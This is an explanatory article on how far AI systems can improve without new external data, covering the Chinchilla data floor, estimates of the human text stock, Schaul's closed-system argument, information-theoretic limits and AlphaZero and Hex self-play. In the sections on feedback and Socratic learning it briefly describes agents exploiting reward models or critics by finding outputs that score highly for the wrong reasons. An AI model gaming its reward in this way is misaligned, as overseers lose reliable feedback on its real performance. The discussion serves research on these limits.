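# Scaling laws for AI improvement without new external data

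## How performance depends on data and compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well an AI model performs from its size, the amount of training data and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers find one by training many small models, measuring how well each performs and fitting a curve to the results. Developers then use the curve to plan models that are too expensive to train more than once. The best-known laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing.

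The classic scaling laws assume that the supply of text keeps up with the supply of compute, which may not hold. An AI system that receives no external data, meaning no new text, human labels or measurements of the world, can still train by rereading its existing text, generating its own text, playing games against itself or attempting problems that a program can check. The classic laws don't show how far more compute and time can improve such a system, but they do quantify how much missing data reduces performance.

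### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In ordinary English, a token is about 0.8 of a word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large model has billions of them. Training has the model predict each next token in a text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

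Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of unseen text. A loss of 1.87 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens (e^1.87 ≈ 6.5).

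Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train or run a model. Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as operations that grow in number with the length of the passage, but it is a close approximation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted the operations in more detail for six models and found totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

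A system that has run out of outside data can train on text it generates or train again on text it already has. Generating text needs only the prediction step, which takes about 2N operations per token, and training on that text takes further compute. The D in 6ND counts every token processed, whether or not it is new, so a second pass over the same text takes as much compute as the first, though the model generally learns less from it.

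### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Human writing is partly unpredictable (no reader can be sure how a sentence will end), and no amount of training removes that. The second term, A/N^α, is the penalty for a finite model: even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. The third, B/D^β, is the penalty for finite data, because the model has taken a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. The derivation assumes that the model sees each piece of text once. (Chinchilla itself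 bent this a little, reading its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times.)

The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text, and halving the size penalty takes a model nearly eight times as large.

For a fixed compute budget C, the best split between model size and data is the point where one percent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Under the fitted formula, both should grow at roughly the same rate as the budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which made the results of short runs worse than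 they needed to be. They tested their own recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and used about the same compute, but was trained on at most a quarter as much text.

### The data floor

If only one trillion tokens of text are available and each is used once, the data penalty is 410.7/(10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.18, regardless of model size. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.69 + 0.18 = 1.87.

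The table shows this calculation with the original constants. The last column gives the loss for the same compute if new text were unlimited and the developer always chose the best split.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss, text fixed at 1 trillion tokens | Loss, unlimited new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 1.86 |
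| 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.88 | 1.81 |
| no limit | no limit | 1.87 | 1.69 |

With unlimited text, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining loss above E. With fixed text, the curve starts out almost the same, then flattens. By the third row, the developer with unlimited text already has a lower loss than one with fixed text can ever reach.

The floor's height depends on the exact formula, but its existence doesn't depend much on it, since Kaplan and colleagues had also found diminishing returns when either model size or data was held fixed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original numbers were off because the fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead Chinchilla author confirmed, and because the published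 exponents had too few decimal places. The new fit has E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which puts the one-trillion-token floor at about 1.90.

The correction changes what the floor consists of. The part that more text could remove falls from 0.18 to about 0.085, and the rest moves into E, which cannot be reduced. The data constants are also uncertain, with a standard error on B of 1,293, more than half its value. The numbers also vary with the training text. The fit to the C4 web corpus in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) implies a floor near 1.96, though losses on different corpora aren't strictly comparable.

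The Chinchilla paper's practical advice has held up better than the constants in its formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the paper's model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, but that about 20 tokens per parameter was the best ratio under every interpretation. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows. The alternative formula in *Skaling* (2026) has a lower prediction error in most tests. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, caution that the exponents can also change with how a network learns or how the data was prepared.

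The floor therefore depends on the training text and the training method. Using more compute to train a bigger model can't lower it, but a better training method might, by changing B or β. Hoffmann and colleagues urged future work to raise the exponents.

### How much human text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimate that the effective stock of public human-generated text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

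Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index of the web, which holds roughly 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. A token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the index contains about 510 trillion tokens. Much of this text is junk or near-duplicate. From experiments on filtering, they judged that between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. They then scaled the total back up, by at most a factor of five, because training on the same text more than once can still help a model. The 300 trillion figure therefore includes an allowance for repetition, and the stock of distinct, usable text is smaller.

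Training sets had been growing by about 2.4 times a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If that trend continues, the median estimate is that the stock will be used up in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

This forecast replaced an earlier one that had proved too early. In 2022, Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It moved the date after new results showed that carefully filtered web pages could match or beat curated collections such as books and papers, and that models tolerate repeated data. The June 2024 figures appear to be Epoch AI's latest on the question, so at the end of 2026 the forecast's range of dates has begun, but its median date is still in the future. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still treated data as one of several bottlenecks that might slow progress before 2030.

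The date when the stock of text runs out also depends on how developers train. Training on twenty tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but this ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers therefore train smaller models on far more text than the ratio recommends. This uses up the stock faster. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training with five times the recommended ratio would bring the date forward to 2027.

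Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. Developers could still train larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would give gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold more compute before the curve flattened. For a dataset of that size, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss floor of about 1.73 with the original constants or 1.83 with the re-estimated ones, both within 0.04 of E. These figures extrapolate to 600 times the largest dataset in the fit, so the second decimal is unreliable. If they are roughly right, though, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have little left to gain in predicting human text.

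### Loss is not capability

A model might improve a great deal even if its average loss barely changes, because loss is averaged over every token and most tokens in a text are routine. For example, the key step in a proof may take up a few tokens in a thousand, so getting much better at proofs could have little effect on the average.

Lower loss usually goes with better performance. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. But Gopher scored higher in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it got 37 percent to Chinchilla's 32. Random guessing would get 25 percent, so both models did poorly in that subject and the gap may be noise. Still, the results show that a model can get better at predicting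 every kind of text tested, including mathematical text, without visibly improving on a related exam.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, the work developers do after pretraining a model to predict text, such as refining it for particular tasks. Pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains, so the lowest achievable loss doesn't by itself limit them.

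### Three meanings of "no new data"

People use the phrase for quite different situations, and the data floor bears on them differently.

The simplest case is a *fixed corpus*, where the system keeps the text it had when the supply stopped and gets nothing else. It can reread that text, rewrite it, or derive consequences that no author stated, but it has no independent way to check which are right. The Chinchilla law applies most directly to this case, with D fixed except for whatever repetition adds.

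A *fixed corpus plus a verifier* gives a system more to learn from than the corpus alone. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker or a test that runs a piece of code. The system attempts a problem many times, the verifier judges each attempt, and the system trains on the results. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the verifier identifies which one, and neither the corpus nor the model may have been able to supply that information. More compute allows more attempts and so more verdicts, but only on questions the verifier can judge. The natural measure of performance is the share of problems solved. That share may well have a ceiling, but we can't calculate it from the Chinchilla constants.

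With *rules only*, the system uses no human text. A board game program supplies the legal moves and determines the winner, and the system generates every game it learns from. The entropy of human writing is therefore not a factor, and the amount of data grows with the compute available for play. The only outside information is the rules and whatever the designers built into the learning method.

Even if a language model sees no human solutions while training on checkable mathematics, it has a verifier and has already learned from trillions of tokens of human text.

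## The claim that a closed system is limited only by time and resources

A system that receives no new outside text can improve only through its own computing. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that an agent in such a closed system can master any capability, provided that its feedback is good enough, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources. This position paper contains no experiments. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses where the limits lie and deliberately sets aside whether anyone could build such a system soon.

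### The agent and the observer

Schaul's closed system has no inputs and no outputs. It contains an agent, which does have inputs and outputs and changes as it learns. In a game-playing program, for example, the agent is the network that picks the moves, and the rest of the system is the rules, the opponent and the training code. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. The observer can watch the agent at work or test a copy of it, but can't pass the results back in, because that would open the system.

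So the agent learns from a proxy inside the system, such as a loss, a reward function or a critic (a model that scores outputs), and never directly from what the observer cares about. For example, an observer might want a good mathematician, while the proxy counts the proofs that a checker accepts. Schaul's illustration is a hypothetical system of this kind that gradually progresses to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

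Schaul calls a process self-improvement if the agent's outputs influence what it later learns from and its performance rises. "Socratic learning" is self-improvement in which both the inputs and the outputs are language. The name comes from Socrates' way of refining knowledge through dialogue, without collecting observations. Schaul asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers who deliberate undisturbed for millennia.

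### Feedback, coverage and scale

Feedback directs learning, so it has to be informative (not too sparse, noisy or delayed) and stay aligned with what the observer wants throughout training. Staying aligned is harder, because a reward function that works well on a weak agent's outputs may fail once a stronger agent finds outputs that score highly for the wrong reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some of its actions, can't fix a faulty reward function, though it can correct bad behaviour when the reward is right.

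Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the system's own data includes. A self-improving agent shapes the data it learns from, so it can narrow its own experience without anything inside the system detecting it. Good feedback doesn't prevent this, because even a critic that ranks every pair of answers correctly can't reward a good answer that the agent never produces.

Scale means enough compute, memory and experience. Schaul's argument about scale relies on the track record of reinforcement learning, in which fairly simple algorithms, given enough experience and compute, have solved problems that once seemed out of reach, from backgammon to Go and StarCraft. The details of the algorithm affect how quickly an agent learns, but Schaul writes that "the asymptotic outcome seems a foregone conclusion".

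Schaul reaches the headline claim by treating scale differently from the other two conditions. Extra compute doesn't repair a flawed critic, and may just help the agent find the flaws sooner. It also doesn't lead the agent into situations it has no reason to explore. Schaul therefore counts feedback and coverage as limits in principle, whereas a shortage of compute is only a "temporary obstacle" if compute and memory keep growing exponentially. Once feedback and coverage are in place, the agent is limited only by the resources it has had so far. This is why the abstract describes improvement as "only limited by time, as well as gradual misalignment concerns".

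The claim that a closed system is limited only by time and resources is weaker than it sounds. It gives no rate of improvement, so a system that needs ten times more compute for each small gain would satisfy it as well as one that improves every day. It also requires the agent's capacity to grow, since Schaul accepts that whatever stays fixed in an agent's structure caps its eventual performance. The track record consists of famous successes, mostly in games with an exact score, where feedback is probably least of a problem.

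Schaul acknowledges that no training method for language models in use in 2024 supplied enough feedback for Socratic learning. Next-token loss is grounded in real text, but it only loosely matches what people want from a model and can't guide the model beyond that text. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. Developers can close it again by training a reward model to imitate those preferences, but an agent can learn to exploit that model, which is least reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

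Schaul's remedy is to have the agent play many "language games", each with its own rules and scoring function. A reliable score is much easier to write for a narrow game than for language in general. This reduces the feedback problem but doesn't remove it, because something still has to choose which games are worth playing. Schaul suggests a "meta-critic" that judges each game by its overall contribution, perhaps after the agent has played it for a while, which requires less precision than scoring every output. But Schaul concedes that if the agent also invents and selects its own games, the process has no well-defined feedback, and leaves open whether a stand-in such as learning progress would be enough.

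### The objection that computing creates no information

An older objection, that a system can't create information by processing what it already has, applies even when feedback is perfect. The popular version is that synthetic data is like a perpetual-motion machine, because a model that learns from its own text would get out something that nobody put in.

The theorem behind this is the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about X disappear when one learns Y. Suppose that a system learns about X only through some data D, and ends training in state Z. Then

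I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Processing can lose information about X but can't add any, even if it uses random numbers along the way.

For example, someone tosses two fair coins and writes down only the first result. The pair of results, X, contains two bits of information, and the note, D, contains one. A computer that has the note will guess the second coin correctly only half the time, even after running for a century.

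Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to a model that trains on its own outputs. In round t, the model Z_t writes a training set, and the next model, Z_{t+1}, learns from that set alone. It follows that

I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t)

in every round. At best the loop preserves what the model knew about X. Real training uses finite samples and imperfect optimisation, so Li and colleagues expect some loss each time, and this is their explanation of model collapse, the decline of models that train repeatedly on their own text.

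They also describe a case from their own work. A model had to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to infer, and it then trained on its own past judgements. It accepted fewer replies each round, until it was rejecting nearly all of them, although the replies hadn't changed. Each round of criticism looked reasonable on its own. They give no figures, so this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, but it illustrates the drift that Schaul worries about.

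Li and colleagues don't conclude that synthetic data is useless. If an external signal S also shapes the training, the bound becomes

I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t)

where the last term is what the signal adds to what the model already knows. In the coin example, S could be a person who saw the second toss and says whether a guess is right. One answer supplies the missing bit.

Li and colleagues treat a verifier as an external signal, while Schaul puts the proof checker inside the closed system. A theorem-proving program with a checker is therefore open by Li and colleagues' definition but closed by Schaul's, so some of the apparent disagreement is about where to draw the system's boundary.

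A proof checker is a program that applies known rules. If the system already has those rules, every verdict follows from what it has, so the added term I(X;S|Z_t) is zero. By this measure the checker contributes nothing, yet its verdicts are obviously useful to a system searching for a proof. Similarly, the best move in every chess position follows from the rules, so whatever a chess program gains by playing against itself can't be information in this sense.

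### What the inequality leaves out

Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to draw inferences. It describes what could be inferred from the data by an ideal reader who needs no time or computing resources to work out every consequence.

A multiplication table adds nothing to the rules of arithmetic, since anyone who knows them can work out all 144 entries of a twelve-by-twelve table. But the table saves work by storing the results of earlier computation. Finding 12 × 12 takes one lookup instead of eleven additions, and long multiplication uses the same few entries again and again.

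The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (Gwern, 2025) makes this argument about language models. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can generate a large number of games, and a language model trained on the transcripts can then play fast chess fairly well without searching ahead. The transcripts contain no information that the rules don't, and a short search program could beat the model if it had enough compute. So training has put computation into the model. Similarly, a model that writes many answers to a question and then trains on the best one learns to do in one attempt what used to take many. This requires some way to tell which answer is best, so it depends on feedback, as Schaul's argument does.

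No amount of computing can recover the second toss in the coin example, but enough computing can recover every entry in the table. The objection is therefore decisive against a closed system that lacks facts about the world, but largely irrelevant to one that lacks the consequences of what it already has. Most real tasks presumably need some of both.

### Information for a reader with limited compute

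Two lines of work replace the ideal reader with a limited one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a set V of predictors that the reader may use. The V-information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is mutual information and the data processing inequality holds, but the inequality can fail if V is smaller.

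Their example is a message encrypted with RSA. With unlimited computing, the encrypted message and the plain one are equally informative about the sender's plans. For a reader who only has ordinary language skills, the encrypted message has almost no usable information until it is decrypted. This shows that processing can create usable information, but it depends on the decryption happening outside V, and V-information doesn't count the computation that takes. The example also needs an outside input that it doesn't mention, because decrypting RSA with little computation requires a private key, which someone has to supply. The multiplication table is a cleaner example.

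Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, bring in the cost of computing through a time limit, and also separate structure from noise. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within the time limit T. Choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

which is the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. For the winning program, the length |P| is the epiplexity of the data: the structure that a reader with this much compute can learn. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random to that reader. Alternating zeros and ones have low values of both. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there's nothing to learn.

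The theorems establish more about noise than about structure. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches k random bits into n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Finzi and colleagues prove that it raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits, so a fixed program can create information for a reader with limited computation. But this information is only apparent randomness, and the epiplexity of the output stays close to constant. On structure, they prove that some datasets have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. They call this a very modest amount, and the proof doesn't identify any such dataset. Both results depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions: that pseudorandom generators exist, and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

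The case that computing can create *learnable* structure therefore rests on experiments. Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a rule sets each cell's colour at the next step from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern quickly and then had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as compute increased. The three programs are almost identical and take the same compute to run, so a system that generates its own data can easily use its compute on output that is trivial or hopeless to learn from.

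A second experiment trained two models on the same human chess games. One was given the moves of each game followed by the final position, and the other was given the final position first. Putting the position first makes the data harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the position could have arisen. After further training on two new tasks, the model given positions first was about equally good at chess puzzles and significantly better at judging who was ahead, so reordering the data was enough to improve one skill. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

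They also show that if the loss follows a Chinchilla-type law, adding compute extracts more structure from a fixed dataset of D tokens, but the epiplexity approaches a limit proportional to D^(1−β). With the original Chinchilla value of β, ten times more data raises this limit about fivefold.

### Learning as a gain in speed

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) measure the value of learning by the time it saves. They assume that every task comes with a verifier that recognises a correct solution. A solver can then list all possible answers and check them one by one. This always works eventually, but if the answer is 1,000 bits long, it could take 2^1000 attempts, or about 10^301.

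Schaul's claim is easy to prove in this setting, but nearly uninformative. Feedback is perfect and enumeration covers every possibility, so the system needs only enough time and doesn't have to learn. Achille and Soatto call such a solver a savant, because it gets everything right by brute force, without insight. Finzi and colleagues saw a small version of this effect under rule 54. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the best model switched abruptly to what was probably a step-by-step simulation, and the epiplexity dropped. The interesting question about a closed system with a verifier is how quickly it reaches an answer.

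Achille and Soatto define the search time for a solution h as T(h)/ν(h), where T(h) is the number of steps in the solution and ν(h) is the probability that the model produces it. A 100-step solution that turns up once in a million attempts takes 100 million steps to find. Training on past solutions, D, makes good steps more probable, and the speed-up is the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

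log speed-up = log ν(h|D) − log ν(h)

With logarithms to base 2, the right-hand side is the number of bits that D provides about h. Ten useful bits make the search 1,024 times faster. The equation follows almost directly from the definition of search time, so it is more a restatement than a discovery, but it makes the multiplication table's contribution measurable.

They then ask how large the speed-up can get. Suppose that some process q generates both the past solutions and the new one, each independently. The past solutions can help with the new one only by revealing something about q. How much there is to reveal depends on K(q), the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces q. So

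log speed-up ≤ K(q)

The derivation again uses the data processing inequality, this time as a limit on speed. If a simple process generates the tasks, more solved examples stop helping after a certain point.

In practice the bound is loose. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it allows a speed-up by a factor of up to 2^1000, far more than any system could use. The bound also applies to an idealised solver that favours answers with short descriptions from the start, which real models don't do. Suppose every answer is the same string of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones. The ideal solver would try such a simple pattern almost immediately, so it has little to gain from learning it. A solver that starts by guessing at random would save about 1,000 bits of guessing by learning the pattern, even though K(q) is far below 1,000. A neural network trained on a game with short rules may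 also have a lot to gain, and the bound can't be used to estimate how much.

The independence assumption also fits closed systems badly, because a self-improving system chooses its next problems based on what it has already solved. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that even in ordinary training, the test tasks don't come from the same process as the training data.

Human writing may not have a finite K(q). Achille and Soatto adopt Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern in which the information one stretch of text carries about the next grows as a power of its length, with an exponent of about 0.8 for natural language. If the law holds, the possible speed-up has no fixed limit and is greatest on problems with long solutions, but a solver needs more training text to get close to it. That would be a reason to expect new human text to stay valuable even where a verifier is available.

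### Questions for each case

None of these results settles how far a real system can go. In *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report on how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat the question as open. They think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it, because developers may be able to use compute to produce new data by having models spend more of it improving their own outputs, running simulations and letting agents interact with an environment. But they regard feedback that works for general abilities, and beyond human level, as an unsolved problem. They also raise the possibility of an "abstraction barrier". For example, they think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. This thought experiment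 illustrates the worry but doesn't show that it's justified.

Genewein and colleagues call for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from early measurements where self-improvement levels off. In the meantime, the evidence comes from particular systems, and the arguments above suggest what to ask about each one:

- What came from outside? Calling a system closed doesn't answer this. The rules, the starting model, the problem set, the verifier and the researchers' own adjustments to the method can all carry information in.
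- What gave the feedback? An exact checker, a learned critic and the model's own opinion leave very different amounts of room for drift.
- What shape does the curve have? A gain for every day of training and a gain for every tenfold increase in compute are both compatible with "only limited by time", but they imply very different futures.
- Where does it stop, and why? A curve can flatten because the task is nearly solved, the feedback has stopped distinguishing good outputs from better ones, the agent has stopped exploring, the model is too small, or the researchers ended the run. If Schaul is right, a system that has good feedback and broad coverage, and still has something left to learn, should stall only for lack of resources.

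## Learning board games by self-play

Board games probably come closer than anything else to meeting Schaul's conditions. The rules decide who has won, so the feedback is exact, and a program can generate as many games as its compute allows. Go was long the hardest of the classic board games for computers. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human expert games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

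### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which is built around a single neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for every possible move and a value v, which predicts whether the player to move will win. Its parameters start random, so at first both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions reached so far through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high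 P and turns to others if those lead to low-value positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path.

The moves that the search tries most often are usually much stronger than the network's first suggestions. The program plays one of them, searches again for the other side, and continues to the end of the game, when the rules give the result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

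(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the share of the search that went to each move. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) The first term measures how badly the network predicted the winner, and the second measures how far its move probabilities were from the search's. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

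In self-play, the search does computation that the network hasn't done, and the rules determine the result of each game. Training stores both in the network, much as a multiplication table stores the results of repeated addition. Training the network only to copy its own moves would not teach it which ones were good.

Some knowledge still came from outside self-play. Besides the rules, Silver and colleagues gave the program the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one. They borrowed the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search settings using a network from an earlier run. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, and it used the same settings for all three games except for the amount of random exploration.

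### Why games suit self-play

This loop depends on features that many tasks lack. The rules of a board game are exact, so the search can work out what follows from any move without trying it in the real world. Simulation is also fast, and AlphaZero needed only 40 milliseconds per move in its chess training games. Finally, the winner is unambiguous, though Go needed stricter rules to make it so. Human scoring rules aren't well defined until the players have settled the borders between their territories, so AlphaGo Zero trained with rules designed for computers.

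Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. Two copies of the same program are evenly matched from the first random game onwards, so the results stay informative. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) lacked this advantage in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, where they trained a new network against a finished Go program. The new network would have lost almost every game, so they started it against early, weak versions of the program and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

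### Elo ratings

Elo ratings measure playing strength by predicting results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76 percent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 percent. Only differences matter, so researchers can put zero wherever it is convenient.

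AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that also used human games. Based on that 327-point gap, AlphaGo Zero should win about 87 percent of games between them, and it won 89 out of 100.

The formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption, and Go can too, even when one of the players is superhuman.

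### Training time and hardware

The table shows how long the programs trained and when they overtook a strong earlier program. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi, and AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The AlphaZero figures come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

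| Training run | Training time | Self-play games | Program overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, after 36 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, by the end |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, in under 2 hours |
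| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |

The training times were short because AlphaZero used a lot of hardware. It played the games on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips and trained the network on 64 newer ones. A single older chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games. Almost all the compute went into producing data, which a developer with a supply of human games would not have to generate. DeepMind (2018) later described a longer Go run, which took 13 days and surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours.

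Training on human games gave faster early progress than self-play but led to a weaker player. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert moves. It was stronger than the self-play network at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

In all these runs, strength rose steeply and then more slowly. The World Economic Forum (2017) put AlphaGo Zero's rating at more than 4,000 after the three-day run, compared with about 3,700 for the best human at the time. The 40-day run used roughly twelve times the compute, because it played six times as many games with a network twice as deep, but its final rating was less than 1,200 points higher. The two ratings may be based on different thinking times, so this comparison doesn't precisely measure how strength grew with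 compute. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish less than halfway through its chess training and improved only slowly towards the end.

It's hard to tell from these curves why they flatten. The programs might have been approaching perfect play, or their networks might have been too small to learn more. In chess, strong players also draw so often that the Elo scale becomes compressed. To separate these explanations, researchers need games simple enough that perfect play is known.

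### Hex and the cost of a larger board

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple, and a researcher can make the game harder by enlarging the board. On boards up to 9×9, an existing program called MoHex plays perfectly. Jones set perfect play at zero Elo, so weaker players have negative ratings.

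Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies during training, which gave 2,800 agents of different strengths, and these played about 700 million matches. All the training took about 500 hours on a consumer graphics card.

Each agent improved from random play and then levelled off, often below perfect play. To find the best possible result for each amount of compute, Jones took the highest rating that any agent had reached with that much training. Along the rising part of the curve, these ratings fit the formula

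Elo = 510 log₁₀(C) − 430b − 4,400

where C is training compute in FLOPs and b is the board size (9 for a 9×9 board). Below this range agents play no better than chance, and above it the rating stays at zero, because nobody can improve on perfect play. The best agents matched MoHex.

For example, on a 9×9 board the formula gives a rating of −620 for 10¹⁵ FLOPs and −110 for 10¹⁶. The difference is 510 points, so the agent with ten times more compute has a winning probability of

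1 / (1 + 10^(−510/400)) ≈ 0.95

Another tenfold increase in compute would bring the agent to perfect play, only 110 points higher, and it would beat the agent trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs 65 percent of the time. Under the fitted formula, agents reach perfect play at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Jones's fastest agent reached it in about three hours on one graphics card.

According to Jones, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, although the fitted slope implies 71 percent. This roughly matches a toy model in which each player gets a number of random draws proportional to its compute, and the highest draw wins. By analogy, extra compute might work by giving an agent more strategies to choose from, but Jones notes that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

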